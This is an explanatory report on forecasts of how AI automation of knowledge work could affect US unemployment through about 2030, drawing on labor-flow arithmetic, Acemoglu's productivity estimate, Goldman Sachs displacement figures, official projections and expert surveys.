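# Will AI Automation of Knowledge Work Raise US Unemployment? Forecasts, Models and Evidence for the Next Three to Five Years

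## How unemployment is measured and where it stands now

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some US office work, from drafting reports to writing software, and economists disagree about how this will affect unemployment by about 2030. Some expect almost no rise. Others expect a modest rise as millions of people lose their jobs and mostly find new ones, and a few think the unemployment rate could pass 10 percent. The rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, half a percentage point lower than a year earlier. Much of the disagreement is about what the rate counts and what causes it to change.

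### Who counts as unemployed

The unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey, not from records of who draws benefits. Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 households, with roughly 110,000 people, and ask what each person did during a particular week. Under the definitions in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, anyone who did any paid work that week is employed. Anyone who had no job, looked for one in the past four weeks and could have started is unemployed, and so is a worker waiting for recall from a temporary layoff. The employed and the unemployed make up the labor force, and the unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that is unemployed. Labor force participation is the labor force as a share of everyone aged 16 and over, excluding people in institutions such as prisons and those on active military duty.

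When a claims clerk at an insurance company loses a job because software now handles the claims, the bureau may count the clerk in one of three ways. A clerk who applies for other jobs is unemployed. If the same clerk makes deliveries for pay one afternoon in the survey week, the clerk is employed. A clerk who enrolls in a nursing course and stops applying is out of the labor force, because the bureau does not treat attending a course as looking for work. Some displaced workers leave the labor force for good, and the unemployment rate is a little lower than if they had kept looking. A graduate looking for a first job is unemployed even though no employer has laid anyone off.

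The unemployment rate measures fairly well how many people are looking for work and can't find it, but it poorly reflects cuts in hours or pay and the number of people who have given up looking.

### A pool that fills and drains

In October 2026 employers made 5.4 million hires, while 5.2 million people left or lost jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). Many of these people never become unemployed, since they go straight to another job or retire. Two narrower flows matter for the unemployment rate. The separation rate, *s*, is the share of employed people who lose or leave their jobs and become unemployed in a month. The job-finding rate, *f*, is the share of unemployed people who find a job in a month.

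Write *u* for the unemployment rate, so that 1 − *u* is the share of the labor force with a job. Each month *s*(1 − *u*) flows into the pool and *fu* flows out. The pool holds steady when the two are equal, and solving *s*(1 − *u*) = *fu* gives

*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, puts *s* at 0.92 percent a month and *f* at 23 percent for the US labor market in normal times. The steady rate is then 0.92 / 23.92, or about 3.8 percent. Halving the job-finding rate to 11.5 percent raises the steady rate to 0.92 / 12.42, or about 7.4 percent. Doubling the separation rate to 1.84 percent instead gives the same result (1.84 / 24.84), because the steady rate depends only on the ratio of *s* to *f*.

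The formula ignores people who enter or leave the labor force. Even so, *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators* (2026), a working paper from one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, reports a strong correlation between the official unemployment rate and the rate that the two flows imply.

With about 164 million people employed, doubling *s* means that an extra 1.5 million people lose their jobs and become unemployed every month. A single wave of layoffs has a more temporary effect. If a million people lost their jobs at once, the unemployment rate would jump by about 0.6 of a percentage point, but at the normal job-finding rate half of that increase would be gone in under three months. The effect of displacement on unemployment therefore depends on how many people lose their jobs, how long the displacement lasts and how quickly people find other work.

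### Why a hiring freeze differs from layoffs

Halving *f* and doubling *s* eventually produce the same unemployment rate, but they do so at different speeds and hurt different people. The table shows the rate month by month, starting from 3.8 percent.

| Months after the change | Hiring slows (*f* halved) | Layoffs rise (*s* doubled) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 5.8% | 6.8% |
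| 12 | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Eventually | 7.4% | 7.4% |

Layoffs raise the unemployment rate quickly because twice as many people become unemployed each month, starting with the first. Each of them still finds work in a little over four months on average (the average wait is 1/*f*). When hiring slows, no more people than usual become unemployed, but they stay unemployed for nearly nine months on average, so the rate rises slowly. Slower hiring hurts anyone looking for work, including new graduates, parents returning to work and people whose last job ended for reasons unrelated to AI. Layoff counts would look normal, since they don't include the white-collar jobs that employers never created.

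When jobs are hard to find, people also hang on to the ones they have, so *s* falls and unemployment rises less. Korinek and colleagues estimate that a little over half of normal separations move in step with the job-finding rate. In the example, halving *f* would then lower *s* to about 0.67 percent and put the steady rate near 5.5 percent instead of 7.4. A hiring freeze that looks severe to job seekers can therefore raise the headline rate fairly little.

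### The position in November 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its latest monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026), on December 4. In November, unemployment was 4.0 percent, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5 percent and 7.8 million a year earlier. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, the rate was 2.4 percent, down from 2.9 percent. But a separate survey of employers found 6,000 fewer jobs than in October, and the bureau cut its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs.

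Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, found only one earlier quarter since 2000 in which unemployment fell while job growth was this weak.

One explanation for the lower rate is that people gave up looking for work, but the evidence for this is weak. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, wrote that the rate fell for "the wrong reason", since the labor force shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. The monthly figures fit that explanation, since unemployment fell by 200,000 while employment rose by only 22,000. But the survey's margin of error for the number of unemployed is about 300,000 either way, so the one-month drop could be sampling error. The number of people outside the labor force who say they want a job also fell by 547,000 in November, and it would probably have risen if many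 discouraged workers had stopped looking.

The official labor force figure is 170.5 million, down from 171.5 million in November 2025, mostly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed the population estimates it uses to weight its survey. The new estimates, introduced in January 2026, contain fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women over 65. The bureau's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) shows that this change alone cut the measured labor force by 1.4 million and participation by 0.4 of a point, but left the unemployment rate unchanged. The bureau did not revise the earlier months. On a roughly comparable basis, the labor force grew by about 400,000 over the year, as employment rose by about 1.3 million and unemployment fell by about 900,000. These rough calculations suggest that unemployment did not fall because people left the labor force.

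A better explanation is that the economy now needs very few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. This number, called break-even job growth, depends on how many people join the labor force each month, which has dropped sharply as baby boomers retire and immigration falls. Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, estimate that it peaked at about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023 and was slightly below zero in the last five months of 2025. Other estimates that Wolfers collected range from around zero to 77,000. Actual job growth averaged 47,000 a month from September to November 2026, which is enough to lower unemployment by most of these estimates, but not by the highest.

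A month of small job losses is therefore no longer much cause for alarm. Murray and Vidangos (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, note that when the labor force barely grows, a month of losses is almost as likely as a month of gains. Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026) quotes them as saying that even a loss of 100,000 jobs in one month of 2026 "would not be unusual".

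Cheremukhin and colleagues' break-even number is lower partly because participation has declined, and they concede that it is hard to tell in real time how much of that decline reflects a weak economy. If participation had held constant, their figure for the end of 2025 would have been about 30,000 jobs a month. If AI pushed people out of the labor force, that would lower the break-even number and make the job market look healthier than it was.

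Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, described the November report as "low hire, low fire", and the flows into and out of unemployment fit that description. The number of people unemployed for less than five weeks fell by 623,000 over the year, so fewer people are becoming unemployed. Of those who are unemployed, 28 percent have been looking for work for six months or longer. Hires in October were 3.4 percent of employment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). But openings have picked up. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that the openings rate rose from 4.0 percent in December 2025 to 4.6 percent in October, led by finance and professional services, two fields where one would expect AI to affect jobs early. Employers can advertise jobs for months without filling them, though,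 so more openings may not mean more hires.

For comparison, unemployment peaked at 10.0 percent in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and at 14.8 percent in April 2020, when the pandemic shut much of the economy. The 2020 peak came largely from temporary layoffs, and the rate fell below 7 percent by the end of that year. After 2009, the rate stayed above 8 percent for almost three years. Each percentage point of today's labor force is about 1.7 million people, so 10 percent unemployment would mean about 17 million people out of work, 10 million more than now.

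### Knowledge work and what AI does in it

Most of the concern is about knowledge work, meaning management, professional, sales and office occupations. Korinek and colleagues, who call it cognitive work, put it at 62.4 percent of US employment, or about 100 million people. The category includes teachers, nurses and shop assistants as well as accountants and programmers, and much of the work is done away from a screen. In normal times, about 2.9 percent of knowledge workers are unemployed, compared with 5.4 percent of other workers.

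Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or, on some measures, already does. Even a high score is not a forecast of job losses. Estimates vary widely by measure. Korinek and colleagues use one based on the tasks for which people use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, at work, with half weight for tasks where Claude only assists. By that measure, exposure averages 22 percent in knowledge work and 1 percent in all other occupations. Ratings of what AI could feasibly do are higher.

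AI's effect on a worker depends on how people use it. It can automate a task by performing it in place of the worker, or augment the worker, who still performs the task but does it faster or better. About half of the use of Claude through its chat service looks like automation, in that the user hands over a task and the model carries it out. The share is about three quarters where businesses connect Claude directly to their own software.

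As of December 2026, leading AI systems can draft and analyze documents and work as agents, carrying out multi-step jobs on a computer with little supervision. In software, they often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Time savings across ordinary work are smaller. Korinek and colleagues use starting values, based on field trials and leading firms, that amount to a cut of roughly a quarter to a third in the time a task takes. Estimates from people's conversations with Claude imply a cut of about 80 percent.

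### Forecasts and scenarios

*What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) collects several unemployment forecasts for 2027. Professional forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed expect the rate to average 4.3 percent, the Congressional Budget Office expects 4.5 percent, and J.P. Morgan expects about 4.1 percent. None of them expects a large rise that year, from AI or anything else.

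A scenario works out what would follow if certain assumptions held, without saying how likely they are. Korinek and colleagues "attach no probabilities to" their scenarios for 2030. The 7.4 percent figure in the worked example is also a scenario. It follows from assuming that the job-finding rate halves, and the arithmetic doesn't show that the rate is likely to halve.

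## The view that AI will barely raise unemployment by 2030

People who accept that AI works can still expect unemployment to stay near 4 percent if they think that AI will be worth using in only a small share of the economy's tasks for several years, and that companies, courts and regulators are slow to change how people work. History gives this view some support. In October 2025 Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, noted that the US capital stock (buildings, machines, software and so on) was seven times larger than in 1950, while unemployment was unchanged. His advice was to "let the disruption occur", according to a table of officials' remarks compiled by Yardeni Research (2026).

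But a good 75-year record doesn't rule out five bad years, so the case depends on more specific claims about how much work AI will take over and how soon.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, gives the best-known estimate of how much AI will raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labor and capital combined.

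The estimate uses Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. The theorem implies that when a task becomes slightly cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the percentage saved times that task's share of total spending. For example, if processing invoices accounts for 2 percent of spending and software makes it 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 percent less labor and capital. Companies will also rearrange their work to make more use of the cheaper task, but for a small saving this adds almost nothing, because the old arrangement was already close to the best one. The estimate therefore requires only how much of the economy AI affects and how much it saves there, not a detailed model of the economy.

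Acemoglu gets to the answer with four numbers:

- **Tasks exposed to AI: 19.9 percent of the economy.** This comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who had people and the language model GPT-4 rate whether such a model could at least halve the time a task takes.
- **Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate within ten years: 23 percent.** For the rest, setting up the system would cost more than it saves. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, which is software that interprets images.
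- **Labor cost saved on those tasks: 27 percent.** This is the average from two trials, one with customer-support agents (14 percent) and one with professionals doing writing tasks (40 percent).
- **Labor's share of the cost of those tasks: 57 percent.** The rest is capital, which the formula assumes AI does not make cheaper.

Multiplying the first two gives 4.6 percent, the share of tasks that AI will affect within the decade. Multiplying the other two gives a cost saving of about 15.4 percent on each of those tasks. The product of all four is 0.71 percent, the result in the first draft. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), an early reaction by another economist, stressed that this is the total for ten years, or 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu later lowered the average saving to a little over 14 percent, which reduced the result to 0.66 percent, the figure in both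 his Fortune column (2024) and the published paper.

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate is probably too high. The two trials covered tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn because they have a clear measure of success. Many other tasks depend on context and have no such measure, so a model has less to learn from and should save less. After allowing for these harder tasks, Acemoglu put the ten-year gain below 0.55 percent in the draft.

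### From productivity to unemployment

The paper estimates productivity and does not forecast unemployment, but we can roughly estimate the effect on unemployment from its inputs. In the extreme case, AI would do all the work in that 4.6 percent of tasks, which is the work of about 7.5 million of the 164 million people employed. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 63,000 people a month, compared with about 1.5 million who leave or lose a job and become unemployed in a normal month. If all 63,000 became unemployed each month and then found work at the normal pace, the steady unemployment rate would rise from about 3.8 to 4.0 percent.

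If AI instead cut the labor those tasks need by 27 percent, the number would be about 17,000 people a month and the unemployment rate would rise by 0.04 percentage points. The monthly household survey couldn't detect a change that small.

Economists who advise the New York Fed made a similar point without the arithmetic at their April 2026 meeting. According to the minutes (New York Fed, 2026), they noted that manufacturing employment took 50 years and several outside shocks to fall from a third of the population to a tenth. They added that the sectors most exposed to AI, such as tech, employ only a small share of the workforce, which limits how much AI can reduce total employment. That second point depends on measuring exposure by sector. Accountants, clerks and managers work in every sector, and knowledge work makes up more than 60 percent of employment.

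### Why capable technology can spread slowly

Acemoglu's 23 percent is about whether automation is profitable, but organizations may take years to automate even where it is. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to spread through the economy at a similar pace. They separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces better AI methods, innovation turns those methods into useful products, and diffusion is the adoption of those products by people and organizations. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion is getting law firms to use the tool widely. Law firms' payrolls change only at the diffusion stage.

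The adoption of electricity in factories shows why that stage can take so long. Factory owners who swapped a central steam engine for a central electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, once owners had put a small motor on each machine, rebuilt the factory floor and reorganized the work. An insurance company that gives its claims clerks a chatbot is much like the factory with a central electric motor. To cut many jobs, it would have to redesign how a claim moves through the company, connect the model to old databases and decide who handles the unusual cases.

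The company also remains liable for mistakes. If software wrongly denies a claim, the insurer must deal with the regulator and the lawsuit, so it has good reason to keep people checking the output until the system has a long track record. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where errors have serious consequences, AI use lags decades behind what is technically possible. They also put little weight on exam scores and benchmarks, which track progress in methods but are a poor guide to usefulness at work. Narayanan's slides from a World Bank conference talk describe a "big gap between models and products".

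The essay also claims, according to the critique *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that a growing share of people's work will consist of controlling AI. The claims clerk would then keep the job and spend more of the week supervising the software that handles routine claims. Whether the company would need as many supervisors as it had clerks depends on how many more claims it takes on.

One objection to this view is that AI has spread unusually fast. Michael Barr, another Fed governor, said in February 2026 that the share of large firms using AI had risen from 33 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that people can get access to AI tools instantly but integrating them into work takes time. Barr himself compared generative AI to the personal computer after 1984, which spread about as fast. That comparison is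 fairly reassuring, since the computer changed office work over many years and US unemployment was lower in 2000 than in 1984.

The argument is strongest for hospitals, courts, banks and other places where mistakes have serious consequences and regulators oversee the work. It is weaker for marketing copy, routine programming and simple customer support, where a manager can easily check the output and no regulator has to approve the change. The comparison with electricity also makes the slow view look somewhat stronger than it is. Offices can use AI over the connections they already have, new companies can organize themselves around it from the start, and AI systems can write some of the software that connects them to a company's records. Slow diffusion also protects people who already have jobs better than people looking for one, because a company can stop hiring junior staff in a week, well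 before it has redesigned any of its work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that the effects of advanced AI, "even if transformative, will unfold slowly", according to a notice for one of Narayanan's talks, the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). If they are right, AI would barely raise unemployment by 2030, even if its eventual effects are large.

### What the official projections assume

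The two main official projections show no AI-related rise in unemployment. The table combines projections from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in *By the Numbers* (2026) with Federal Reserve policymakers' median projections from September 2026. The Fed figures come from its *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) and EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16*. CBO's figures are annual averages, and the Fed's are for the fourth quarter.

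| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | 4.6% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Fed median, September 2026 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% | – |

For the years after 2028, the nearest guide to the Fed's thinking is the unemployment rate that its policymakers expect in the longer run, which was 4.2 percent in June, according to Yardeni Research's *FOMC SEP Monitor*. CBO also expects 4.2 percent after 2030, though its forecast starts too high because CBO finished it in December 2025 and unemployment has fallen since. Despite others' fears of a wave of job losses, Fed policymakers in September cut their median forecast for 2027, which had been 4.3 percent in June.

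In its full outlook, CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more businesses adopt generative AI, but it still expects unemployment to decline slowly. It also expects an aging population to hold back the supply of labor, and employers to add only 31,000 jobs a month in 2027 and a little over 40,000 a month in the years after that. Both figures are within the range of current estimates of break-even job growth, the number of new jobs needed to keep the unemployment rate steady.

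The Fed's projections are not based on a common assumption about AI. Each policymaker submits the outcomes he or she considers most likely, given "assumptions about other factors likely to affect economic outcomes", according to a note reprinted in Metals Mine's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections* (2026). The median therefore combines up to 19 policymakers' separate views about AI.

Federal Reserve policymakers have sounded more worried about AI than their median forecast suggests. In December 2025, some of them thought it "could also damp job creation", according to minutes quoted in TrendMacro's *FOMC Minutes* (2025). In March, The Star's *Fed races to adapt to AI promises and pitfalls for jobs, inflation* (2026) reported that they seemed to lean toward the view that AI will raise structural unemployment, which lower interest rates could not easily offset. The discussion had shifted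 by September, when the staff treated AI mainly as a source of business investment and higher technology prices, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). For now, then, building data centers adds to demand, which supports employment.

These projections are reasonable central forecasts, but they add little independent evidence about AI. A forecaster who sees a 10 percent chance of mass displacement would still publish a most likely unemployment rate near 4 percent. Today's low unemployment rate is also weak evidence. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary from August 2026, argues that the usual labor measures would probably not show the Fed which AI scenario is under way. The share of work hours in which people use AI and AI's share of electricity use would differ much more between scenarios.

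### Which of Acemoglu's inputs still hold

Acemoglu chose the inputs in 2024, from studies of even older AI models, but the 27 percent saving is still in line with the starting values that Korinek and colleagues take from field trials and leading firms. In June 2026 Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said that companies "haven't seen the productivity yet". Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), which quoted Daly, also reported a World Economic Forum survey in which economists expected notable gains in most sectors to take another two years, a longer wait than they had expected at the start of the year.

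But 27 percent now looks low as a guess for the whole decade. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an experiment with translators, argued that the same trials would show larger effects with better models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) extended the experiment to consultants, data analysts and managers, and found that each year of progress in leading models was associated with an 8 percent cut in the time a task takes. Projected five years ahead, this gives a productivity boost of 175 percent. When the paper uses that number instead of 27 percent in Acemoglu's formula, it gets a gain of about 20 percent over the decade, nearly 30 times Acemoglu's.

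Much of that difference comes from how the paper uses the formula. It leaves out the step that counts only the 23 percent of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate. It also treats a productivity gain as a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175 percent more productive does 2.75 times as much in an hour, so the time per task falls by 64 percent, and no saving can exceed 100 percent. The next table changes Acemoglu's draft inputs one at a time.

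| Inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's draft | 0.7% |
| Labor saving of 64% instead of 27% | 1.7% |
| All exposed tasks profitable instead of 23% | 3.1% |
| Both changes | 7.2% |

The results in the lower rows are rough, because Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small savings, but they show that the 23 percent matters most. It is also the input with the weakest basis. Svanberg and colleagues asked whether it would pay a company to build a computer vision system for a particular task. A language model needs far less customization, since the same model can draft letters, summarize files and write code, and the developer spreads the cost over millions of users. Korinek and colleagues' measure of exposure, based on actual use of Claude, already averages about 14 percent of tasks across all jobs, three times Acemoglu's 4.6 percent. The two figures aren't quite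 comparable, because a task can count as exposed when only some of the people who do it use AI. Even so, it is hard to believe that only 4.6 percent of tasks will be worth handing to AI by 2034.

The main reply to newer evidence is still that if companies automate the easiest tasks first, returns fall as AI moves on to harder ones. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) repeated this argument in October. AI's recent successes are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because by "hard" Acemoglu means that success is difficult to measure, and AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A computer can't check the answer in the same way when the task is settling a dispute between two departments. Probably the biggest open question about the estimate is how much office work is like programming in this respect and how much is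 like settling the dispute.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's economic effects as a whole but leaves out the most important channels. One of these may be faster scientific research, which could raise productivity without making any existing office task cheaper. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes some models in which faster research leads to explosive growth and others in which the steps that are hard to automate hold back progress. The omission probably matters less for unemployment by 2030, because discoveries take years to turn into products, and new products tend to create jobs as well as destroy them.

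### When a small productivity gain comes with large job losses

Even if Acemoglu is right that the productivity gain will be tiny, many people could still lose their jobs. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe two opposing effects of automation. It takes tasks away from workers, but it also makes production cheaper, which leaves customers and owners with more to spend and so creates demand for labor elsewhere. With "so-so" automation the second effect is weak, because the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces. For example, when a phone menu replaces a receptionist, the receptionist loses a job, but the company saves only a little and callers wait about as long as before.

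For a given amount of displacement, workers fare worse when the productivity gain is small. Suppose software takes over tasks that make up 10 percent of spending and does them 5 percent more cheaply than people did. By Hulten's theorem, productivity rises by 0.5 percent. That is less than in Acemoglu's estimate, yet workers lose more than twice as many tasks as the 4.6 percent in that estimate. If the software did the tasks 80 percent more cheaply than people, workers would lose the same tasks, but productivity would rise by about 8 percent and people would have far more money to spend on things that other workers make.

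The reassuring number in Acemoglu's calculation is therefore the 4.6 percent of tasks, and the 0.66 percent gain is weak evidence about jobs. The formula counts a saving the same whether AI replaces workers or helps them. The 4.6 percent also depends on the 23 percent figure from computer vision.

The view partly holds even without that number. If AI took over every exposed task, all 19.9 percent, within five years, about 540,000 extra people a month would lose their jobs. If they found new jobs at the normal rate of 23 percent a month, unemployment would settle at about 5.2 percent, a clear rise but a smaller one than in most recessions. The job-finding rate would probably fall, though, because more people would be looking for work and employers would need fewer of them. If it fell to 18 percent, unemployment would settle at about 6.5 percent.

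## The view that millions lose jobs but most find others

Millions of people could lose their jobs to AI without unemployment rising much, as long as employers cut the jobs gradually and most of the people affected find new ones within a few months. Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs expect AI to displace about 15 million US workers over ten years, twice as many as in the extreme case based on Acemoglu's inputs, but they still expect unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year.

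### How Goldman Sachs gets from productivity to lost jobs

Goldman starts from a forecast that AI will raise labor productivity, or output per hour of work, by 15 percent once companies have fully adopted it. Its economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong think AI could automate 25 percent of all work hours, according to Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*. If output stayed the same, a 15 percent productivity gain would let employers cut hours by 13 percent. But output usually grows with productivity, so Goldman uses past technologies to estimate how many jobs such a gain would eliminate.

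The latest ratios come from a note Briggs published on October 22, 2026. The most detailed account of its arithmetic is in Chinese, by 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*. For every 1 percent that new technology added to productivity in the past, 0.5 to 0.6 percent of workers lost or left their jobs, and hiring fell by about 0.2 percent of employment. Multiplying these ratios by 15 gives 7.5 to 9 percent of workers displaced, and a further 3 percent drag on employment from slower hiring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported the displacement figure as "up to 9%".

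Goldman Sachs' earlier *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) put the displaced share lower, at 6 to 7 percent, or anywhere from 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. The estimate rose because the bank now expects each 1 percent gain in productivity to displace as much as 0.6 percent of workers, up from a little over 0.4 percent. Its productivity forecast was 15 percent both times. Since 9 percent is well inside the original range, the revision is weak evidence that the outlook has worsened.

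Goldman checked the ratios against data on individual industries, which gave almost the same numbers as data on the whole economy. It also looked at 25 occupations that earlier technology had hit hard, such as proofreaders, travel agents and bank tellers. Employment in them fell by an average of 25 percent over five years, and photo processors lost nearly 60 percent of their jobs. Most of the decline came from more people leaving or losing jobs, and less of it from slower hiring. If AI follows the same pattern, unemployment will rise faster than it would in a hiring freeze. But Goldman picked these occupations because technology had hurt them, so they are a poor guide to the average job, and the bank treats them as close to an upper limit.

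A bigger weakness is that the method multiplies the effect of a 1 percent gain by 15, which assumes that job losses rise in proportion to the gain. When digital cameras put photo processors out of work, most other occupations were still hiring. AI may affect bookkeepers, customer service staff and paralegals in the same few years, leaving each group with fewer jobs to move into.

### Lost jobs and lasting losses

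The 9 percent includes everyone who has to leave a job, even those who soon find another. The headline of PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) is therefore easy to misread. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in June, Briggs said the same 15 million workers would be "reallocated to new positions" and did not expect permanent job losses.

Briggs' reason is that the US economy already creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. A 5 percent increase in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over the decade, exactly the number displaced. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that job creation will increase, or that it will do so when people need the jobs. Briggs called this timing "the bigger question".

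Acemoglu, a guest on the same podcast, said that no economic law makes job creation match job destruction, and expects some net job losses over the next five years, but "less than two to four percent". Although smaller than Goldman's 9 percent, such a loss could mean higher unemployment because it is what remains after people have moved into new jobs. A net loss of 4 percent would raise unemployment by almost 4 percentage points if nobody left the labor force. Acemoglu gives those figures as an upper limit, but that increase would be well above any in Goldman's forecast.

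### From displaced workers to the unemployment rate

Two numbers determine how much a given amount of displacement adds to unemployment:

extra unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced per year × average job search in years.

Suppose AI displaces 9 percent of workers, or 15 million people, evenly over ten years, and each takes four months to find work, which is about the normal time. Each year 0.9 percent of workers lose their jobs, and about a third of them are still looking at any moment, so unemployment rises by 0.3 points, from 4.0 to 4.3 percent. Now suppose AI displaces the same 15 million people over three years and each search takes a year. Then 3 percent of workers lose their jobs each year, and unemployment rises by about 3 points, to 7 percent.

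| 9 percent of workers displaced over | 4-month searches | 8-month searches | 12-month searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | +0.3 points | +0.6 points | +0.9 points |
| 5 years | +0.6 points | +1.2 points | +1.8 points |
| 3 years | +1.0 points | +2.0 points | +3.0 points |

The table overstates the rise in unemployment a little, because some displaced workers go straight to another job and others stop looking. But it leaves out slower hiring. Each hire that an employer doesn't make adds as much to unemployment as a layoff, so Goldman's extra 3 percent could make each figure up to a third larger. In the table's worst case, a rise of 3 points would become 4. Spread over ten years, the effect would be very small, since 3 percent of employment is about 4.9 million hires, fewer than employers made in October 2026 alone.

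Goldman derives its own unemployment figure from historical data, in which each 1 percent productivity gain from new technology raises unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points at the peak, and the effect is gone after about two years. The full 15 percent gain would add 4.5 to 6 points if it came all at once. Spread over ten years, it comes to 1.5 percent a year, and the early effects fade before the later ones arrive. If each effect builds and fades evenly over its two years, unemployment is about 0.45 to 0.6 points higher throughout. This rough reconstruction matches the estimates the bank published in August 2025 (half a point) and January 2026 (0.6 points, or about a million people). If the same gain came over three years, it would add 1.5 to 2 points. Briggs says in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) that the effects are "much larger" if AI displaces people early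 in the decade.

A rise of 0.6 points is twice what four-month searches would produce. It would fit searches of six to eight months, depending on how much of the rise comes from slower hiring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that displaced workers now take about five weeks longer to find a job. That is a real hardship for them, but it would add only about a tenth of a point to the ten-year case. Searches would last a year only in a much weaker job market. But layoffs could easily speed up as searches get longer, because Goldman also finds that companies tend to save automation layoffs for recessions, when jobs are hardest to find.

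So far, displacement is well below the forecast pace. Fifteen million people over ten years is 125,000 a month. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimated that AI had slowed job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. The 16,000 is net of jobs that AI helped create, so the gap between actual and forecast displacement is smaller than these figures suggest. The bank expects the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). If the ten years have barely started, most of the 15 million will lose their jobs after 2030. But the cuts may come faster than an even spread suggests if companies are only putting off cuts they could already make.

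Neil Thompson of MIT, another guest on the June podcast, gave a reason to expect gradual change. Thompson's research suggests that AI usually improves across many tasks at once, like a rising tide, rather than suddenly at a few, like a crashing wave. Workers can then see the change coming, and some can move before they lose their jobs. Thompson conceded that this doesn't protect anyone if AI improves fast.

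### What economists and AI experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put similar questions to a wider group than Goldman's single team between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it, so people with a strong interest in AI may be overrepresented.

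The median economist expected unemployment to rise from 4 percent in 2025 to 5 percent in 2030. Respondents also made forecasts assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, including everything that freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks do. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and their median forecast for unemployment under it was only 6 percent.

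But that 6 percent leaves out people who stop looking for work. Economists expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6 percent in January 2025 to 61.0 percent by 2030, and to about 59 percent with rapid progress. The gap between their forecasts for slow and rapid progress is 2.2 points, or nearly 6 million people. If those people kept looking for work without finding it, unemployment in the rapid case would be about 9 percent. AI experts and superforecasters gave similar main forecasts for participation, at 61.1 percent and 62.0 percent.

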